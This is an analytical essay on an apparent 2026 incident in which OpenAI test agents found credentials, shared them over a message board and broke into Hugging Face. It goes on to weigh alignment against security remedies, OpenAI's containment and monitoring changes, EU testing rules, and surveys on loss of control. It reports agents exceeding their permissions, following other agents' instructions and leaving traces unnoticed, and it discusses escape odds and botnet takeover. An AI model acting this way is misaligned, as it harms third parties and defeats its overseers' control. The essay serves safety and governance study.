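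Alignment has a similar weakness. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents, and any agent that tries to escape has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. If they all try, there is about an 86% chance that at least one gets out. If training gets 99 in every 100 agents to stop when a task turns out to be impossible, there is still about a 2% chance that at least one of the remaining 200 gets out. The company would get the same 2% by skipping the training and making the sandbox a hundred times harder to escape. If it did both, the chance would be about one in 5,000.

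On these figures, it hardly matters which remedy comes first, so the company should probably start with whichever is cheaper or quicker. But the calculation treats the agents as independent, and in July one agent found the credentials and hundreds used them. That is a good reason to keep agents from communicating, whatever else a company does, because otherwise the least restrained agent can pass what it finds to all the others.

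A third remedy is to develop AI more slowly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to "pace the frontier" because safety work was falling behind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz that it was "a good time to slow down". Slowing down gives people time for the other remedies, but they still have to decide how to use it. A company that paused for two weeks and then resumed in the same sandbox would be no safer.

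AI governance specialists pointed out that no law had required OpenAI to tell anyone about the break-in. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage to property. Mackenzie Arnold, director of US policy at the think tank LawAI, told Booth that only the most serious incidents would meet this standard. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said the version that legislators first passed would have covered the break-in, and that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

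### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

On 14 September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) tried to reconcile the competing explanations of the break-in. They are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose dangers people can manage much as they have managed those of earlier technologies. By then other incidents had come to light, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on a software repository. They wrote that most of the AI safety community saw a crisis of alignment, while most practitioners saw companies neglecting basic precautions, and that this polarisation was doing harm.

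On the main question, they agreed with practitioners that OpenAI's protections were inadequate, that known methods would have prevented the break-in, and that the incidents were primarily about security. They also rejected the assumption, which they consider common in the AI safety community, that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic because there is no end to what it might do. They proposed identifying specific dangers and building defences against each, starting with cyberattacks because agents can carry them out without human help. They said biological and military risks need similar work.

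But Kapoor and Narayanan do not accept that practitioners already have the answer. They use "AI control" for the work of keeping agents within limits even if the agents are badly aligned, and say it involves more than applying 30-year-old methods to something new. Control will keep up with improving agents only if people invest in it, so they want research on better methods, work to turn existing research into tools that engineers can use, and changes inside companies to make sure the tools are used. Those company changes are governance work, and Kapoor and Narayanan think standards for how AI companies run themselves could also slow frontier AI development to a safer pace.

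They agreed with the AI safety community that the need was urgent, but expected an extra dollar to do more good in control than in alignment. OpenAI's hundredfold improvement offers some support for this view, because it came without retraining the model. But a safety researcher might still want the retraining. If changing the instructions can suppress a behavior, changing them again may bring it back, and testers sometimes have good reason to remove the safeguards.

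Kapoor and Narayanan also wanted policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. This could appeal to both sides, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to improve both its sandbox and its training. But this incentive may be weaker than it seems. Hugging Face's losses were limited, and its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, so a lawsuit seemed unlikely. An agent could also do more damage than any company could pay for. Liability probably works best for accidents between these extremes, and disclosure rules would have to cover the small ones that serve as warnings.

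They admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. They also admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field such as hacking.

They had predicted that dangerous abilities would appear gradually, giving society time to react. They thought this prediction had held up too, because rogue agents had become notorious while still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. They credited the AI safety community with keeping companies under pressure.

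The evidence for that prediction is mixed. The agents left tens of thousands of messages behind, but more than two months passed between the first note in May and the alert on 19 July. Poorly hidden traces are reassuring only if somebody is looking for them. The known incidents are also a biased sample, because any in which the agents hid well would be missing from it. Companies could test the prediction by planting bad behaviour in some of their own runs and counting how often their staff notice.

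Wildeford's July warning also applies to this middle position. If best practice may not be enough for models that are better than people at finding ways out, a policy built mainly on control needs a way to tell when control is failing. Kapoor and Narayanan were only "cautiously optimistic" that control could keep pace.

### Practitioners and the warnings of catastrophe

Three days later, several security experts expressed more confidence in existing methods. In CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne said the attacks deserved to be taken seriously, but objected to people using cybersecurity as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". In his view, "AI can hack everything" does not lead to "AI can control everything", let alone to human extinction. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, said companies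 could monitor agents and limit their permissions. He accepted that this would mean sacrificing some speed and capability, but called that a familiar trade-off in security.

Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that people could not unplug a frontier model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that the most capable models need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres. He put the chance of Anthropic's best models escaping in this way at zero.

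Tait's point about hardware is strong, but it doesn't cover what happened in July. The agents attacked Hugging Face remotely while the models stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could stop them by ending their runs, but it didn't begin to do so until 19 July, more than a week after the break-in started. Until then, the ability to unplug the models made little difference.

Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the botnet would spread, survive or evade the police. Their disagreement repeated the older dispute over evidence. Practitioners now had a working demonstration of agents acting together against their instructions, but not of anything close to a takeover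 of the internet, and each side could cite the demonstration as proof of what it already thought.

By 20 October the dispute had itself become news. The TIME article *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) described two communities clashing over how to keep AI under control and who decides whether it is safe. The second question is partly about professional authority. Security practitioners are the natural people to certify an AI company's test environment if the break-in was an ordinary security failure, but their approval would not be enough if it was a failure of alignment.

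### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI changed how it described the incident. In July it published the news under the heading of security. By September, it explained in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue but had since concluded that models "resorting to misaligned strategies" had driven it. OpenAI's technical report has one chapter of lessons on security and another on alignment.

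OpenAI's first large measure was to slow down. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in some training, citing the break-in and early signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. In late August, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. A pause best fits the AI safety reading of the break-in, and Altman said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". But OpenAI used part of the time to strengthen its own research systems and test them by attacking them, as security practitioners had asked.

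Several of OpenAI's changes fit the practitioners' reading. It built more isolated sandboxes, began testing them continuously with simulated attacks, and tried to ensure that one compromised system could not open a way to the internet on its own. In October it also ended live internet access during the training of frontier models, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). That is closer to the nuclear industry's approach, though a model that can't reach the internet in training may learn less about using it safely.

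Other changes are based on the assumption that the model itself was at fault. OpenAI began rewarding models for recognising a broken task and either stopping or asking what to do. It is also training them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to issue any, and to stay within their original permissions on long tasks even if they find someone's credentials. These changes directly address what the agents did in July, but a different failure might not involve an impossible task or a message board. OpenAI says it is also looking for more general methods.

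Monitoring fits both explanations of the break-in. OpenAI now requires it for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Security practitioners would recognise the alarms and on-call staff, while the idea of monitoring a model's written reasoning comes from AI safety research. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test kept running because nobody saw a need to stop it.

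On 28 September OpenAI added a proposal that would suit AI governance specialists. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. These documents would be based on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make one as rigorous for AI. Outsiders could check such a document, but only if the company let them see it.

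In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged these measures by stage. Containment comes first, while a model is still in research. Alignment tests and close monitoring follow when OpenAI's own staff start using it, and protections against misuse are added for the public. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives two details. A training job stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. When someone orders a research job to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. The automatic stop is probably more useful, because in June the slow part was deciding to order a stop.

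## Joint work so far and the case for more of it

OpenAI's response to the break-in combined stronger sandboxes, changes to training and a proposal for safety documents. A company can adopt all of these without its security practitioners and governance specialists working together. People who want more collaboration claim the two groups would get better results together than separately. Collaboration could improve results in at least four ways, each of which depends on conditions that often don't hold.

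### How collaboration could help

Practitioners can help officials write testable rules. It is hard to test whether an AI agent is "secure", but much easier to test whether it will send customer records outside the company if instructed to by email, because a tester can send the email and watch. Practitioners gave this kind of help when two of them joined the Wassenaar talks on export controls. Lisa Thee of the Global Council for Responsible AI wants to do the same for AI safety. In Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026), she argues that people should set firm limits on what autonomous systems may do, test systems against those limits and make companies prove that they comply.

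A testable rule reduces harm only if the test resembles the real danger and keeps up with attackers. No finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt, as Apostol Vassilev of NIST told Goldman (2026) in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*. A model that passes a fixed list of 500 prompts in March may fail on new prompts in April. It would probably be better for the rule to require new attacks at every test and evidence that the company can limit the damage when one succeeds. But then a company that fails can complain that its rival had an easier tester.

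Practitioners can also check what companies claim. If a company says its test agents can't reach the internet, a practitioner can run a program in the same sandbox and see whether it can get out. The practitioner needs access to the real system, enough time, and confidence that they won't lose the next contract over a bad result. Somebody also needs the power to act on the result. The outside researchers who studied OpenAI's agents had little time and no remit to judge the company's safeguards.

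In return, governance specialists can get practitioners money and legal protection, for example through compliance budgets, safe harbours for testers and liability rules. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, told the US cybersecurity agency in its *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024) that developers have little reason to pay for precautions if they aren't liable when someone uses their systems in an attack. It recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it wasn't careless, and independent audits that include red teaming.

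This helps only if the company spends the money on work that stops attacks. Strict liability could also backfire. A developer that has to pay whenever criminals misuse its model may refuse to offer that model to defenders, who need many of the same abilities.

Finally, each group can point out threats that the other has overlooked. Suppose a government office plans to use AI to sort benefit claims. Its governance staff list 15 ways the system could do harm, its security team separately lists 20, and five appear on both lists. Together they have 30, which is 10 more than the security team had alone. The longer list helps only if the extra entries describe real dangers and somebody has time to deal with them.

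The small overlap may also mean that there were threats neither group found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The same calculation here gives 15 × 20 ÷ 5, or about 60 threats, so the two groups may have missed half. That estimate is probably too high, because the method assumes that both groups were looking for the same kinds of threat. If governance staff looked mainly for unfair decisions and practitioners for break-ins, their findings would overlap little even if few threats remained.

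The groups can compare such lists only if they use words in the same way. The Future of Life Institute asked the agency to support formal definitions of terms such as "audit" and "safety requirement". Khlaaf had criticised this kind of borrowed language from the security side.

### From "adequate" security to a test

The EU's AI Act is a good example of how officials can turn a vague duty into something testable. The Act has extra rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the largest and most capable ones. Their developers must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage of the Act, extends this protection to the model's entire lifecycle where appropriate. Neither text specifies which attackers an engineer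 should defend against.

Developers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Those who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers their defences should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the right defences depend on this goal.

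Suppose a developer lists a disloyal engineer among the attackers it must defend against. Its security team can then write a specific requirement that no engineer acting alone can copy the model's weights out of the company. To test this, the developer hires an outside practitioner and gives her an ordinary engineer's account and laptop. It puts a dummy file the size of the real weights alongside them on the same servers and gives her two weeks to get it out. The developer fails the test if she gets the file out, or if she copies part of it and nobody notices within an hour.

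A regulator with no security training can understand that result, and another practitioner can repeat the test after the developer makes repairs. If the developer had named a leading intelligence agency instead, the same test would be far too easy. An agency could bribe two engineers, tamper with equipment before delivery, or wait a year for somebody to make a mistake.

The developer still has considerable freedom to choose which attackers it defends against. A developer that names only insiders, criminals and other non-state groups is aiming at roughly RAND's third security level, and could pass every test while a foreign government takes the weights. A regulator would have to challenge the developer's security goal as well as check its defences. Passing a test also shows only that one practitioner couldn't get the file out in two weeks with the methods she tried.

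The Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could start enforcing them only in August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). That is too recent to tell whether the Code has made models harder to steal. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Code's third draft with what leading AI companies had already promised or done. Such a comparison can identify which measures would be new for the companies, but a test like the one with the dummy file is needed to find out whether the measures work.

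Nine chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter, including AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. In a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, they described themselves as independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. They didn't list computer security as part of that experience, so it is unclear how much of the security part came from security practitioners.

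The security industry's reaction was fairly friendly. HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* advised companies that signing would help them prepare for the law and win the trust of users and regulators. HackerOne sells security testing, so it gains if more companies have to test. ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, pointed its readers to the requirements on physical security and insiders, which many of its members already handle. Among policy researchers, CSET called the chapter "the clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. A regulator would most want the opinion of someone who had tried to break into a company that follows the Code, and none of these comments came from such a person.

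### Meetings and courses

The AI Security Forum has brought together people from AI, security and policy since 2023. In April 2026 the reporter Sharon Goldman sat in on a similar meeting just outside Washington. Security practitioners, policy experts and standards writers attended, from organisations such as NIST, the SANS Institute and OWASP, a community that publishes security guidance. Rob van der Veer, who founded OWASP's AI Exchange, led the discussion.

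The participants had not yet settled basic questions, such as what it means to measure whether an AI system is secure and whether guidance should focus on a system's capabilities or on outcomes. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning pointed out that most current benchmarks measure how well an AI system performs security tasks, not how secure the system itself is. A model might score 90% at finding flaws in other people's software and still follow instructions hidden in a web page. A policy specialist who didn't know the difference could easily take the 90% as evidence that the model was safe to buy.

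Van der Veer hoped such meetings would reduce the number of overlapping frameworks and give practitioners "a coherent path forward". Goldman describes a field with competing recommendations and little agreement on where to start. One way to judge the meetings is to check whether companies have fewer frameworks to follow in two years' time. But some overlap is useful, because one organisation may catch another's mistake.

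Courses are a slower way to bring the groups together. In July 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, took a group of policy professionals to the San Francisco Bay Area for five days to learn about AI and nuclear security. *On the Ground in Silicon Valley* (Mishra, 2026) describes the programme from the organisers' side. Five days might be enough to learn which questions to ask an engineer, but hardly enough to learn to judge the answers. Practitioners could benefit from a similar week in a ministry or parliament, learning why officials sometimes choose a vague word like "adequate" on purpose. It may be the only word all the negotiators will accept, and it stays usable when the technology changes.

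### The 2026 survey of national security practitioners

In September 2026 IST published a survey it carried out with support from the Future of Life Institute. IST invited 350 people, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Of these respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, and the group included retired generals and former senior White House staff. They answered more than 70 questions and could receive $150 for doing so.

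The 111 survey respondents were national security practitioners, a much wider group than the people who defend computers. Only 16%, or about 18 people, listed cybersecurity among their main areas of expertise, compared with 55% for technology or technology policy and 28% for diplomacy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the 42 people who answered the optional cybersecurity section as mostly cybersecurity experts, but fewer than half of them could have listed it as a main area. The others may have had security experience without listing it.

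IST found its respondents through professional networks and their recommendations, and acknowledges that the sample may include too many people who consider AI an important policy issue. Its partner, the Future of Life Institute, also has a position on AI policy, and in 2025 published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The percentages therefore describe these 111 people better than they describe the US national security establishment.

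Even so, the answers suggest that security people worry about runaway AI as well as attackers. When respondents ranked the top three threats from AI, 72% included misuse by adversaries. Security weaknesses in AI systems and people gradually giving up control to AI tied at 39%. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili telling the audience at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" this would happen. A median of 33% and such a wide range of answers don't support that claim.

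In the cybersecurity section of its survey, IST asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. No respondents were highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built. The survey closed the day before Hugging Face announced its break-in. Two months later, in their account of that incident, Kapoor and Narayanan gave an answer close to that of the 48%.

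The same section gives some evidence that people with an interest in security support governance work. Of those who answered, 93% favoured some kind of regulatory standard for AI's cyber risks, but they disagreed about its form. Federal minimum rules combined with rules for each industry were preferred by 36%, while 31% preferred industry rules alone and 26% wanted federal requirements for everyone. These three results are too close to rank with so few respondents.

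The finding most relevant to collaboration is that respondents doubted the government's ability to check what AI companies tell it. They wrote that officials lacked technical expertise, depended on the industry for advice and could not "independently verify the behaviors of AI systems" before using them for critical work. Some feared that companies would use this dependence to shape policy for profit. Geller (2026) reported the finding under the headline *Government lacks ability to verify AI labs’ claims, experts say*.

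That headline overstates the evidence. The comments came from optional written answers about gaps in the community's understanding of AI, and IST doesn't report how many people raised this one. The US government also has some ability to test models, as CAISI showed with DeepSeek's. But testing a finished model is easier than finding out what happened inside a company during training, which requires the company's cooperation or a legal right to inspect. More practitioners in government would help with testing straight away, but to investigate training they would also need governance specialists to secure that access.

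About three-quarters of respondents considered model testing an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk. When IST asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% named speed of response, 48% named legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38% named coordination between government and companies. Slow response was thus a more common concern than poor coordination, and collaboration could make it worse if it adds another meeting before anyone can act.

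At the launch event, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute proposed a programme to give the best defensive AI tools to water companies, rural power suppliers and local governments, which have few security staff. The programme would use both groups' skills, since governance specialists would have to find the money and decide who qualifies, and practitioners would have to install the tools and keep them working. Verma and Karlen (2026) report in *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security Survey* that in October IST discussed the survey results with people from industry, government and research.

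### Objections to working together

Joint work takes time from people who are already hard to hire. Suppose a company has four practitioners who can test AI systems, and each spends one day a week in meetings with governance staff. The company now gets 16 days of testing a week instead of 20. The meetings are worthwhile only if they make each remaining day at least 25% more useful, perhaps because the practitioners stop testing products that the company was never going to release. This could happen, but a weekly meeting that everyone attends is probably a bad way to achieve it. Practitioners would do better to join when a governance decision depends on a technical fact.

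Both groups may also lose their independence. A practitioner who helped a developer choose its Security Goal will find it awkward to tell a regulator that the goal is too weak, and a governance specialist who spends years negotiating with AI companies may start to see problems as the companies do. The usual remedy is to have some people write a rule and others inspect for compliance. That is harder in a field this small, where the same few experts may advise the company, draft the standard and train the inspectors.

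Independent groups can also notice different things because they don't share assumptions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, make this point about AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, the latter of whom study matters such as bias and accountability. They warn that forcing the two communities together could weaken useful lines of research, and recommend joint work on particular shared problems instead. Governance specialists and practitioners could likewise design the test with the dummy file together without agreeing about whether AI threatens human survival.

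Critics from AI ethics might object that an alliance with security would push aside harms without an attacker, as happened to bias when Britain renamed its AI safety institute. The EU's cybersecurity duty does nothing for people whose benefit claims an AI system wrongly refuses. Security practitioners didn't cause this gap, and governance specialists who focus on catastrophic risk can overlook the same people. But a joint team that judges its work by the number of attacks it stops will tend to look for more attacks. In the benefits office example, somebody has to make sure that wrongful refusals stay on the combined list.

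Sometimes a measure that improves safety makes a system less secure. Suppose a company wants to stop a misbehaving AI agent quickly, so it lets any of its 1,000 employees press the stop button. An attacker who steals a single employee's password can then shut down the agent at any time. If the company lets only five people press the button, and requires two of them to agree, that attack becomes much harder. But a misbehaving agent may then keep running on a Sunday night while somebody looks for a second person.

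Collaboration doesn't remove this conflict, but it may reveal it before an emergency does. The company could let anyone pause the agent for ten minutes and require two people to approve a longer pause. Whether ten minutes is right depends on what the agent does, since a short pause is harmless for an agent that sorts invoices but may be dangerous for one that controls a chemical plant. Neither group can settle that alone, and if they disagree, a manager has to decide.

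### Does collaboration change outcomes?

No study appears to have compared results with and without collaboration between governance specialists and security practitioners. The nearest example comes from Thee's career at Intel, where she helped to lead a project in which technology companies, nonprofits and law enforcement worked together to find sexually exploited children. She reports that the project helped to cut part of the process of getting information to the right police officer from about 30 days to about 24 hours. But this is her own account of her own project, it comes from a different field, and new technology might have saved much of the time even if the organisations had not cooperated.

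Researchers have measured how separate the fields are more carefully than they have measured the results of joint work. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on either subject. They scored each paper by its keywords, from 0 for pure ethics to 1 for pure safety, and scored each author based on all of their papers. They then built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers.

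Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. If the authors who wrote only on safety or only on ethics had chosen one another at random, the figure would have been about 50%. They also tested their results by shuffling the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors. In the real network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks. So the groups are further apart than chance would make them, though not hugely so.

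The 83.1% figure probably exaggerates the separation, because a safety paper written by two people moves both of their scores towards safety. Two authors who have only published together will nearly always get the same label, whatever they think of the other field. Just over half of the authors in the network had used keywords from both subjects, which is surprising in a field that Roytburg and Miller call "deeply insular".

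They also concluded that the links between the fields depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the field labels, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration arises because, in science generally, a few people write with many others.

In the second study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score 3,536 papers for how seriously each dealt with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields. But a paper can get that label just by never mentioning the other field, and the writer of a narrow technical paper may have had no reason to mention it.

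Both methods would need changes to work for governance specialists and security practitioners. Most practitioners don't publish at academic conferences, so a researcher would have to look at who sits on standards committees, contributes to policy reports and takes part in incident reviews. The researcher should label people by their jobs rather than by the joint work itself, which would avoid the problem with the 83.1%, and could again shuffle the labels to find how much mixing to expect by chance.

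Such a study could show whether the groups are working together more than they did in 2023, but not whether anyone is safer as a result. To test that, a large company could choose 20 of 40 AI projects at random for a joint review. The other 20 would get separate reviews by the same kinds of staff, with the same total hours, so that the joint teams wouldn't do better just because they had more time. Before the reviews, someone not involved in them would plant ten faults in a test copy of each system, five that cause harm only if someone attacks the system and five that cause harm without an attack.

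That makes 200 planted faults on each side. If the separate reviewers found 100 and the joint teams found 140, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. If the joint teams found only 105, the company would have little reason to reorganise its staff. It should also count weaknesses that need an attacker separately from other faults, because a joint team might find more of the first kind but miss more of the second. A few months later, it would need to check how many of the real faults found in each set of reviews had been repaired.
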